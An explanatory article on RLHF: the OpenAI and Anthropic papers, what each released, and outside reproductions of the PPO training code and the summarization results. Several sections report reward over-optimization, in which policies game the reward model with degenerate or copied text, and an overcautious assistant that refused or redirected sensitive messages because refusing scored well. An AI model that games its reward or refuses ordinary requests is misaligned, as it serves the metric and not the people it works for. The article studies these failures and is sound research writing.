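# Outside replications and critiques of the laboratories' RLHF methods

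## How the laboratories described RLHF, and what they released

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to score answers by predicting those choices, and the language model is then trained to raise its score. Researchers developed the approach on Atari games and simulated robots. Between 2019 and 2022, two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, applied it to text in four papers that made it a standard stage in building chat assistants. Researchers elsewhere have since rerun, rebuilt and criticized that work, and how much they could do depended on what the two companies had published and released.

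The first paper in the series, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summaries and used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

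*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the task to whatever prompts OpenAI's customers wrote. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the plain GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes conversational assistants of up to 52 billion parameters trained at Anthropic.

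### From a Reddit post to a reward

In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, a 20-year-old man writes on Reddit that he has his first ever date tomorrow and would like some tips. He will pick up a girl he met at a festival, and they will cycle half an hour to the beach. The model must summarize his post in fewer than 48 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

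Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Given a post, the model learns to predict the summary its writer added, token by token. After this stage, the 6.7-billion-parameter model summarized the post as "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago", followed by a question about what to bring. The summary is readable but omits that this is his first date. Imitation gives a weak signal about such omissions because, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, its objective does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym.

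The second step is the reward model. A labeler reads two candidate summaries of the post and chooses one. Suppose the labeler prefers a candidate that mentions the first date and the cycling. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number for a whole summary where the original would output the next token. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

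Here x is the post, y_w the summary that the labeler preferred, y_l the other summary, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. With invented scores of 1.5 for the preferred summary and 0.5 for the other, the difference is 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries score zero on average.

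The labels that reward models learn from are noisy. In the 2020 training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and on one subset OpenAI's researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time.

The groups also collected comparisons in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Their reward model overfitted when they shuffled those pairs into one dataset, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt in a single batch element.

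In the third step the language model, now called the policy, writes summaries of further posts and the reward model scores them. No person judges these summaries. The policy does not train on the bare score, however, but on the score minus a charge for moving away from the SFT model:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction is the summary's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the SFT model. The average of its logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and gives the KL penalty its name. In Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter run, β was 0.05 and the divergence ended at 14, so the average penalty was 0.7. A summary that scored 1.5 would count for 0.8 after that penalty.

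The penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of output and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. Without the penalty, OpenAI's 2019 policy for writing cheerful stories produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", which evidently received high sentiment scores.

The laboratories disagreed about how much this penalty matters. Bai and colleagues wrote that the term "might actually be wholly unnecessary" and set its coefficient at 0.001, one-fiftieth of the value used in the summarization work. The two values can be compared because both companies' reward scores are in the same units, with a difference in score equal to the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other.

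### How PPO changes the policy

All four papers use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to increase the reward. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published PPO in 2017 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm. The first difficulty in applying it to text is deciding which tokens deserve credit for the reward. The reward model gives only one score, when the policy emits the end-of-sequence (EOS) token to signal that the summary is complete. By then the policy may have chosen forty tokens, some good and some poor.

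PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to predict the remaining reward at each token. Suppose it predicts 0.6 after the opening words of the summary, and 0.9 once the policy has written "first ever date". Those words get credit for the rise of 0.3. A token's advantage adds up such gains and losses from that token onwards, including any KL penalty. In the 2020 work, each further token counted for 5% less than the one before it. A positive advantage means that the summary went better than expected from that point.

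PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, within limits. It maximizes

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where A_t is the advantage of token t, and ρ_t is the token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch of summaries. The clip function holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a good token that had a probability of 0.10 earns nothing more for rising above 0.12, and a bad one earns nothing more for falling below 0.08. The limit is needed because OpenAI went over each batch four times. After the first pass the policy is no longer the one that wrote the summaries, and their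 advantages become a poorer guide to what it should do next.

Clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, limits how far the policy can move during one batch from where it was at the start of that batch. The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the SFT model over the whole of training.

Several parts of this method changed between papers. The 2019 value model shared its network with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because early updates to the value model could damage the policy. This gave higher rewards but required more memory. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a decline they called an "alignment tax". They reduced it by also rewarding the policy for predicting ordinary internet text.

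Bai and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and started from context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Outsiders who wanted to replicate RLHF had to choose among these versions.

### What the companies released

| Paper | Training code | Inference code | Model weights | Preference data | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, OpenAI, 2019 | Reward model and policy, for labels collected in advance | Yes | Fine-tuned 124M models, not the 774M ones | Some of the labels from the main experiments | Main settings in the paper, others as code defaults |
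| Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020 | None documented | Yes, for the 1.3B models | 1.3B supervised, reward and RLHF models | 64,832 comparisons, plus ratings | Detailed appendix |
| Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022 | None | None | None | None, only samples of model outputs | Partial, in the text and an appendix |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022 | None | None | None | Helpfulness comparisons at publication, harmlessness comparisons afterwards | Partial, in the text and an appendix |

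Hyperparameters are the settings researchers choose before a training run, such as the learning rate or β. Inference code only runs a finished model, so nobody can learn from it how the training went.

The 2019 release has the most complete code. OpenAI's GitHub repository, *lm-human-preferences*, trains both the reward model and the policy, but the company had tested it only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It omits the software that gathered labels during training, which mattered for the paper's summaries but not for its story continuations. Ziegler and colleagues also left PPO's remaining settings at the defaults of an existing library, so those values can be found only in code.

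With *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), OpenAI shifted its emphasis from releasing code to releasing data. The repository contains the filtered Reddit posts and the full set of comparisons. Each record includes the model that wrote each summary, an anonymous code for the worker who chose between them, and the worker's confidence. This is enough for an outsider to train a new reward model and study the labelers.

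Anthropic, too, released data. Bai and colleagues shared their helpfulness comparisons at publication and promised the rest, and Anthropic's later description of the dataset covers both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For InstructGPT, the closest of the OpenAI papers to a commercial product, OpenAI released nothing that outsiders could use for training.

### Failures that the laboratories reported themselves

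In their papers, the companies were frank about problems. In the best-known case, from 2019, Ziegler and colleagues reported that they had accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganizing their code, which trained the policy to write what people would rate worst.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that announced the work, describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The post explains this only briefly. Presumably the first flip reversed the whole reward, including the KL penalty, which would have rewarded the policy for drifting away from natural language, and the second flip restored the penalty. The policy was therefore trained to produce fluent English with the lowest possible score. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very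 low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. The post suggests that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have let a labeler halt the run.

In the same paper, the summarization policy copied whole sentences from the source, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers still preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers disagreed when they read the summaries themselves. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that labelers working quickly had taken copied text as a sign of accuracy. The training had worked as designed, but the labelers' preferences it optimized differed from the researchers' own. Stiennon and colleagues responded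 by supervising labelers more closely and regularly checking agreement.

They also ran the experiment that later work on RLHF cites most often as evidence of over-optimization, where training against a reward model raises its score while real quality falls. They trained policies against one reward model with different values of β, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A lower β lets the policy move further; a β of 0.10 ended at a divergence of 3.8, and a β of 0.05 at 19. People liked the summaries more after light optimization, but with heavier optimization their preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising, until the two were anti-correlated.

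Over-optimization is obvious at the far end of the curve, at a divergence of about 250. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post on the paper, includes summaries of a message from a 28-year-old who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimized one begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and degenerates into abuse. The final policies stopped far short of this, at divergences of 14 and 18. The curve comes from an earlier reward model and a single task, so it shows that over-optimization happens but not where it would begin with other reward models or tasks.

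Anthropic found a related pattern with a test that took fewer resources. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Bai and colleagues warned that both reward models might share flaws, in which case the gap between the scores would understate the problem.

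Some of their earlier policies had also learned to answer every remotely sensitive message the same way, recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their harmlessness data. Workers had picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the comparisons showed the model what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply would look like, and the model could easily score highly by refusing.

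The laboratories also admitted weaknesses in their evidence. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off one of their main charts because they had no estimate of the largest source of variation, the randomness between training runs. In one comparison, a model trained on 60,000 labels beat a model trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they put down to noise. Stiennon and colleagues never tested RLHF against the obvious alternative of spending the same money on more good human-written summaries and training on those, which they judged too expensive. OpenAI also attributed part of its gain in 2020 to longer summaries.

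### Why outsiders could not simply repeat the work

The most quoted obstacle to replication is compute. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization policy took roughly 320 GPU-days (a GPU is the type of chip used to train neural networks), or about 40 days on a machine with eight GPUs. That covers training one model once, without repeats using other random seeds. OpenAI acknowledged that such resources were "not available to all researchers".

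PPO also requires a lot of memory, because it uses the policy, the value model, the reward model and the frozen SFT model at once. Stiennon and colleagues made the first three the same size, and at four bytes per parameter those three take up about 80 gigabytes, not counting the other data that training keeps in memory. OpenAI tested its 2019 code on V100 chips, which had at most 32 gigabytes each.

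Even a well-funded outside group could not have started from the same models, because OpenAI had not published the GPT-3-type models it trained from in 2020 and 2022, and Anthropic had not published its own. Using a different model changes the experiment, because people compared the original model's outputs. The 2019 labels came from runs with the 774-million-parameter model, while the public code works with one a sixth that size. Bai and colleagues noticed the same mismatch in their own project when they trained smaller policies on comparisons that came almost entirely from 52-billion-parameter models. The smaller policies improved but were harder to keep stable.

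The human labeling was just as hard to copy. For the 2020 paper, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, trained them, answered their questions in a chat room and used thousands of labeler hours on the training set alone. The results are also measured by human preferences, so an outsider checking the 61% would have to recruit new judges or use another model in their place. Outsiders also can't get most of the prompts used for InstructGPT, because they came from OpenAI's customers.

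OpenAI marks both repositories as archives that will receive no updates. The 2019 repository depends on Python 3.7 and TensorFlow 1.13.1. After moving its files from Google's cloud to Microsoft's, OpenAI added a warning that the code "may no longer work". Still, the 2019 repository was the only one of the four releases that let outsiders read the code a laboratory had used to train its policy.

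## Rerunning OpenAI's 2019 code

In October 2023 Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra published *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a close study of the code that OpenAI had released with its first RLHF paper. It appeared on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains software for training them. The three researchers got OpenAI's original program running, rewrote it in current software, and compared the training curves of the two versions. They also listed about twenty programming choices that a reader would need to copy.

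They focused on the two story-continuation tasks, in which the policy reads an excerpt from a novel and writes 24 more tokens. One task rewards cheerful text and the other rewards vivid description. In an example from OpenAI's paper, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, and the model trained for cheerfulness continued with "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them".

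### Earlier work on the details of PPO

Researchers who used PPO for games and robotics already had evidence that small programming choices could determine their results. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the original PPO paper with OpenAI Baselines, the company's public implementation, and found nine changes to the training algorithm that the paper left out or barely mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards, clipping the value model's predictions and lowering the learning rate over time.

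They then took four of the nine changes and trained simulated walking robots with all sixteen combinations of them switched on or off. They ran each combination with five random seeds and searched separately for its best learning rate. Three of the four changes (reward scaling, a special way of setting the initial weights and the falling learning rate) were necessary for the highest rewards. Across their experiments, the changes affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and trust region policy optimization, the older algorithm that PPO had supposedly improved on.

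In 2022 Huang and other co-authors followed with *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a checklist for people writing PPO for games and simulated robots. Neither work is about language models, but Ziegler and colleagues took their PPO and its default settings from the Baselines library, so there was good reason to expect the same problem in RLHF.

### Getting the original to run

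The team could run the original program only on a machine with eight V100 GPUs that had 32 gigabytes of memory each. Only Amazon rented out such a machine, for $31.21 an hour. The program divides a large batch among eight GPUs and has no gradient accumulation, a technique that processes a batch in small pieces and adds up the results before updating the model. It runs out of memory on a single V100 and on eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each. It cannot run on eight of the newer A100s because TensorFlow 1.x conflicts with Nvidia's CUDA software. OpenAI's instructions mention eight V100s but not how much memory they need.

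Part of OpenAI's training text had also become corrupted or disappeared, so the Hugging Face team substituted similar public datasets and acknowledged that this might affect performance. The 2023 rerun of the original code was therefore not an exact repeat of OpenAI's 2019 experiment.

With data and settings held the same, the old and new programs produced nearly identical curves on both tasks. The evidence is a set of overlaid charts, without a statistical test. Weights & Biases' *Regression Report*, the team's online comparison of its runs with OpenAI's, covers 17 quantities, including the score, the KL divergence, the value model's error and the share of tokens that PPO clips. A match on the score alone would have been weaker evidence, because two programs can reach the same score in different ways.

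Huang, Liu and von Werra matched the curves of the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's model but had nobody judge the text. Their reproduction therefore provides no evidence for or against the headline result of 2019, that labelers preferred the continuations of OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model to those of the untrained model 86% of the time.

### What the paper stated and what only the code contained

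A reader of OpenAI's paper could have learned some of the listed details there and would have missed others entirely.

| Detail | In the 2019 paper | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Divides logits by 0.7 for these tasks | The same |
| Answer with no full stop in the allowed window | Fixed reward of −1 | The same |
| Dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network) | Off | The same |
| Scale of the reward model | Mean 0, variance 1 | The same, set both before and after the reward model's training |
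| KL penalty | One charge on the whole answer | A separate charge on each token |
| Whitening of rewards and advantages | Absent | In every minibatch |
| Initial weights of the value head | Absent | Zero |
| Learning rate | Starting value | Falls to zero during training |
| Initial weights of the reward head | "Random" | A specific spread, for which OpenAI's 2020 paper prints a different formula |

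The temperature is easy to get wrong, even for someone who has read about it. A language model gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities before picking one. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 favours the leading candidates. If two candidates have logits of 2 and 1, a temperature of 0.7 raises the first one's probability from 73% to 81%. A program that samples text at 0.7 but skips the division when it later computes probabilities is training a different policy from the one that wrote the text. When the team skipped the division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

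The rule about full stops exists because the policy always writes 24 tokens, even if it produces an EOS token earlier. The code looks for a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cuts the answer there and passes it to the reward model. If it finds none, it replaces the reward model's score with −1. Ziegler and colleagues called the search for a full stop a crude approximation of the end of a sentence. The penalty is fairly mild because OpenAI had scaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's answers, which puts −1 one standard deviation below average. An answer that would have scored −2 therefore scores higher without a full stop.

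Splitting the KL penalty by token does not change the total, because an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Hugging Face gives an example with the prompt "usually" and the three-token answer ", he would". After one update, the tokens' log probabilities have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. With β at 0.15, its starting value for these tasks, the first two tokens receive bonuses of 0.050 and 0.006 for becoming less likely, and the third receives a penalty of 0.095 for becoming more likely. If the reward model scores the answer at 0.4, that score is added to the last token, whose reward becomes 0.305. The three rewards add up to 0.361, the same as the whole-answer formula gives, but PPO can now attribute each part of the penalty to the token that caused it.

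(As printed, the example lacks the minus sign in OpenAI's formula, and would reward the policy for drifting. This is presumably a slip in the text, since a program with that error could hardly have matched the curves.)

### Whitening and the starting weights

Whitening rescales a set of numbers to a standard deviation of 1. OpenAI's function subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. For rewards it then adds the mean back, and for advantages it leaves the mean at zero. For example, nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1 have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.26. After whitening, they run from 0.05 to 3.15, still with a mean of 1.6.

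This keeps the size of PPO's updates comparable between a batch with widely spread rewards and one where all the answers scored about the same. Centring the advantages also means that even if every token in a batch went better than the value model predicted, some end up with negative advantages, and PPO makes those less probable.

None of this was in OpenAI's paper. Engstrom and colleagues had found a related technique in Baselines, which divides rewards by a running standard deviation. Whitening has since become a documented option in training libraries. Swift, for instance, has a setting for whitening rewards, which is off by default.

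The team also warned that PyTorch's standard variance function divides by one less than the number of values, while TensorFlow's divides by the number itself. With nine rewards, the smallest whitened reward is 0.14 using PyTorch's function and 0.05 using OpenAI's code. A real batch for these tasks holds 1,024 answers of 24 tokens, or 24,576 values, so the two standard deviations differ by only about 0.002%. A programmer checking the port on a toy example would see a mismatch, but it should hardly affect training.

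The value head is the layer that outputs the value model's predictions. Its weights start at zero, so the first predictions are all zero and the first advantages depend only on the rewards, not on random guesses. These predictions are also about right on average, because the reward model is scaled to give the untrained policy an average score of zero. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues instead initialized the value model from the reward model, as Swift does now.

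OpenAI's code and its 2020 summarization paper seem to disagree on how to initialize the reward head, the output layer of the reward model. The code draws the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1), where d is the width of the network, while the paper's appendix gives 1/(d+1). For the smallest GPT-2, where d is 768, the first formula yields 0.036 and the second 0.0013, about 28 times smaller. The Hugging Face team called the printed version a typo, as did Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, when they reproduced the summarization work.

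The difference between the paper and the code may not be an error. The second number in the usual notation for a normal distribution, N(0, σ²), is the variance, while programming libraries generally take the standard deviation. A variance of 1/(d+1) is equivalent to a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1), so on this reading the paper and code agree. The only danger is that someone copies the printed figure into a function that expects a standard deviation.

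Other details on the list matter because OpenAI's code and Hugging Face's library handle text differently. OpenAI's code pads short prompts with a token from outside the vocabulary and numbers the positions so that padding does not count. Users of Hugging Face's library commonly reuse the EOS token as padding. By default, the library also stops generating at an EOS token, and it already adjusts the position numbers during generation. According to a comment in the team's example code, generation collapsed when they supplied those numbers a second time.

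The replication team found one probable bug in OpenAI's code. It gives each of the eight GPU processes its own random seed so that they generate different answers, but it shuffles the dataset with the same seed in all of them.

### How two versions of Adam differ

The team found the most surprising item on the list only when it moved the program from TensorFlow to PyTorch, Meta's library for building neural networks. The item is in neither OpenAI's paper nor, strictly, its code. Both libraries offer an optimizer called Adam, which uses gradients to update a model's parameters. A gradient measures how steeply, and in which direction, the objective changes as one parameter changes.

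For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of its gradients, m, and another of its squared gradients, v. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that parameters with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. A small constant, epsilon (ε), keeps the division from blowing up when v is close to zero. (It has nothing to do with PPO's clipping range, which goes by the same letter.) Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, which Adam corrects by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the number of the step and β₁ and β₂ are decay rates unrelated to the KL coefficient. With α as the learning rate, PyTorch computes

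$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by √(1 − β₂ᵗ) gives

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

TensorFlow computes

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\hat\varepsilon}$$

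The two are identical except for the last term. TensorFlow adds its epsilon as it stands, and PyTorch in effect first multiplies it by √(1 − β₂ᵗ). If a programmer sets both to 10⁻⁵, with β₂ at 0.999, then at step 1 PyTorch's effective epsilon is

$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{1-0.999} \approx 3.2\times10^{-7}$$

which is 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's. It climbs to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ by step 100 and 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ by step 1,000. A style run in OpenAI's paper lasts about 7,800 updates (two million answers in batches of 1,024, with four passes over each), so most of the discrepancy falls within the first eighth of training.

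A smaller epsilon makes the divisor smaller and the step larger, mainly for parameters with tiny gradients. At step 1, the update for a gradient of size g simplifies to α·g/(g + 10⁻⁵) in PyTorch and α·g/(g + 3.2 × 10⁻⁴) in TensorFlow. When g is 0.01, PyTorch's step is 99.9% of the full learning rate and TensorFlow's is 97%. When g is 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's step is 50% of the full learning rate and TensorFlow's is 3%.

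The 2014 paper that introduced Adam contains both formulas, one in its main algorithm and the other in a remark about efficiency. The two libraries use different ones, and neither is a mistake. OpenAI's paper cites Adam for the reward model but does not specify the version, so readers could not tell from the citation which formula OpenAI used.

PPO's clip does little to limit the resulting error, because it acts only on ratios outside the allowed range. At the first update of each batch, the current policy is the same as the one that wrote the answers, so every ratio equals 1 and the clip has no effect. Engstrom and colleagues had pointed out three years earlier that the size of this first step depends on the optimizer, and that nothing in PPO's objective stops it from going too far. In their robot experiments, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit.

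### What the optimizer did to training

To isolate the effect of the Adam implementation, the Hugging Face team saved the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program and fed them to their own. They trained the policy with PyTorch's Adam and with a version they had written to follow TensorFlow's formula, and compared the results after the first two passes.

| After two passes | OpenAI's program, TensorFlow Adam | New program, PyTorch Adam | New program, TensorFlow-style Adam |
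|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far, measured by approximate KL divergence, and PPO clipped 4.4 times as often. One token became 81% more probable, although the clipping range was meant to discourage changes above 20%. Replacing its formula brought every figure back close to the original. The data were the same and only the formula differed between the last two columns, so this is good evidence that the optimizer was responsible.

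The average change in log probability was also 1.7 times larger, so the policy would incur a correspondingly larger KL penalty on its next batch. The team suspected that this could compound, with the penalty influencing the policy more and the score influencing it less. They also suggested a link to a known fault in RLHF training, where the estimated KL divergence turns negative even though the true divergence cannot. They did not test either idea.

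Over whole runs, the two optimizers performed about equally well with the smallest GPT-2. With GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's Adam produced much larger spikes in both score and KL divergence. The spikes were largest on the cheerfulness task, where the divergence reached 17.5 with one random seed. The target in these runs was 6, though OpenAI's paper gives 6 for descriptiveness and 10 for cheerfulness. The team interpreted the spikes as a sign of over-optimization.

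OpenAI's program pulls the policy back by raising β when the divergence is above target, and lowers β when it is below. But the paper's formula limits the change to 2% per batch, so β needs at least 35 batches to double, which is slow compared with a spike in the first updates.

It is less clear how much this matters for the finished model. The spikes show instability early in training, in one family of models on two short tasks, and the team reported no human or model judgments of the text from models trained with the two optimizers. It matters a good deal for replication, because someone who copied every hyperparameter from OpenAI's code into PyTorch would have started with a different algorithm and could easily have blamed the difference in results on the data.

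### The summarization runs

The team gave up on reproducing the summarization half of the 2019 paper. A single run took almost four days, cost about $3,000 at Amazon's price, and used only around 30% of the GPUs' capacity. Training was also brittle. The reward rose, but the policy did not become the "smart copier" of whole sentences that Ziegler and colleagues had described.

*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the version of the study for the 2024 machine-learning conference ICLR, prints some of the failures. In one Reddit post, someone who is expecting a child asks whether to keep trying with relatives who took little interest in the news. The policy's summary has nothing to do with the post and repeats "We're dating now" over and over. The reward model scored it 2.09, about two standard deviations above the average for an untrained model. The KL divergence was 19.45, but with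 β at 0.03 the penalty subtracted less than 0.6, which left a reward of 1.50.

Another summary, of a discussion about a card game, begins with a sensible sentence and an end-of-text marker, then continues with a news item about a family sent to jail. This happens because the 2019 code keeps sampling after the policy outputs the marker. OpenAI's 2020 code stops at the marker.

The failed run is weak evidence against OpenAI's result. Its logs are stored with those from OpenAI's own program, so a bug in the rewrite probably didn't cause the failure. But the conditions were very different from those of 2019, because the model was much smaller and all the labels had been collected before the run. OpenAI had retrained its reward model 19 times on new labels while the policy trained, so that labelers could see and reject what the policy had begun to write. In OpenAI's own tests, a summarization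 policy trained only on labels collected in advance often got facts wrong, and it lost in human comparisons to the policy trained with new labels.

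## Reproducing OpenAI's summarization results with open models

In 2024 Shengyi Huang returned to summarization with a larger group from Hugging Face, the Montreal institute Mila and the Chinese games company NetEase. This time they rebuilt the work on TL;DR from OpenAI's 2020 paper. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") is a dataset of Reddit posts whose writers added their own short summaries. OpenAI's *Code for "Learning to summarize from human feedback"* (2020) only runs the finished models, so the group had to rely on the paper, the public data and whatever they could deduce from that code.

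They started from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they trained an SFT model, a reward model and a PPO policy with four random seeds. They published the models and logs for all twelve runs, including the failures.

Every stage of the reproduction used the same learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶. Stiennon and colleagues had tried at least seven learning rates for their supervised models and reward models, and had trained each reward model with three to ten seeds and kept the best. The rates they chose were 1.7 to 21 times higher than the reproduction's.

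### Whether it was the first

Huang and colleagues call their work the first open reproduction of the "scaling behaviors" in OpenAI's paper. They use the term to mean that larger SFT models write summaries that share more words with the human-written ones (measured by ROUGE), larger reward models predict people's choices more accurately, and larger policies win more comparisons.

CarperAI, an open-source research group, had reproduced parts of the same paper more than a year earlier. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a write-up from late December 2022, covers all three training stages with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. A fuller tutorial, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, followed in January. It reports that PPO lowered the ROUGE scores, as it had at OpenAI, but gives no win rate and only includes some sample summaries for readers to judge. It could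 not test scaling because it used only one size of model.

CarperAI's later paper, which Huang and colleagues do not cite, is a more serious rival to their replication. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) trained policies of 440 million to 20 billion parameters on TL;DR, had human annotators compare the summaries, and released all the models. The annotators preferred the PPO policy to the SFT model more than 70% of the time at about 6 billion and at 20 billion parameters. The paper describes its examples as the "first known open-source replications" of several well-known RLHF models.

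Havrilla and colleagues compared each policy with the SFT model of its own size, so the baseline improved along with the policy. A win rate of 70% at both sizes therefore doesn't show whether the 20-billion-parameter policy writes better summaries than the smaller one. They also trained every policy against the same reward model. Huang and colleagues trained each policy against a reward model of its own size and compared all the summaries with the human-written ones, as OpenAI had done.

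The claim to be first therefore holds for reproducing the scaling behaviour but not the summarization work in general. CarperAI's version followed OpenAI's setup less closely in other ways: it used a β one-tenth of OpenAI's and trained only eight layers of each policy. But it used human judges, which the 2024 reproduction did not.

### How a summary ends

Several of the details that Huang and colleagues list concern a problem with the EOS token that starts with padding. All the summaries in a training batch must have the same length, so the training program fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. It leaves these tokens out of the loss because there is nothing to learn from them. Programmers often use the EOS token as padding as a shortcut.

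Take the summary "Lost my keys." and suppose that the batch needs seven tokens.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary as stored | Lost | my | keys | . | EOS | padding | padding |
| In the loss, with a separate padding token | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| In the loss, with EOS as padding | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The model learns that EOS follows the full stop if EOS and padding are separate tokens. If they share a token, the program cannot distinguish the real EOS from the padding, so it drops all three tokens from the loss. The model still learns to write "Lost my keys." but isn't trained to stop there, so it often keeps writing.

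The base 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had not learned to stop. Given a runner's post about sore knees, it wrote "I'm a runner, but my knees hurt when I run. Any suggestions?" and repeated this until it reached the token limit. Learning to stop is a large part of what fine-tuning adds. Most tokens in the fine-tuned models' summaries were ones that the base model also ranked first, and the differences were mostly at the beginning and end.

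The reward model depends on the EOS token too. It outputs a number at every token of a summary, but training adjusts only the number at the EOS token. One summary by a 1-billion-parameter policy begins "Been with GF" and ends "leave me alone?". The reward model outputs −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token, and only the last of these is a valid score.

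The program finds that score by locating the first padding token and going back one token. If EOS is also the padding token, the program locates the EOS first, goes back to the question mark, and reads 0.24.

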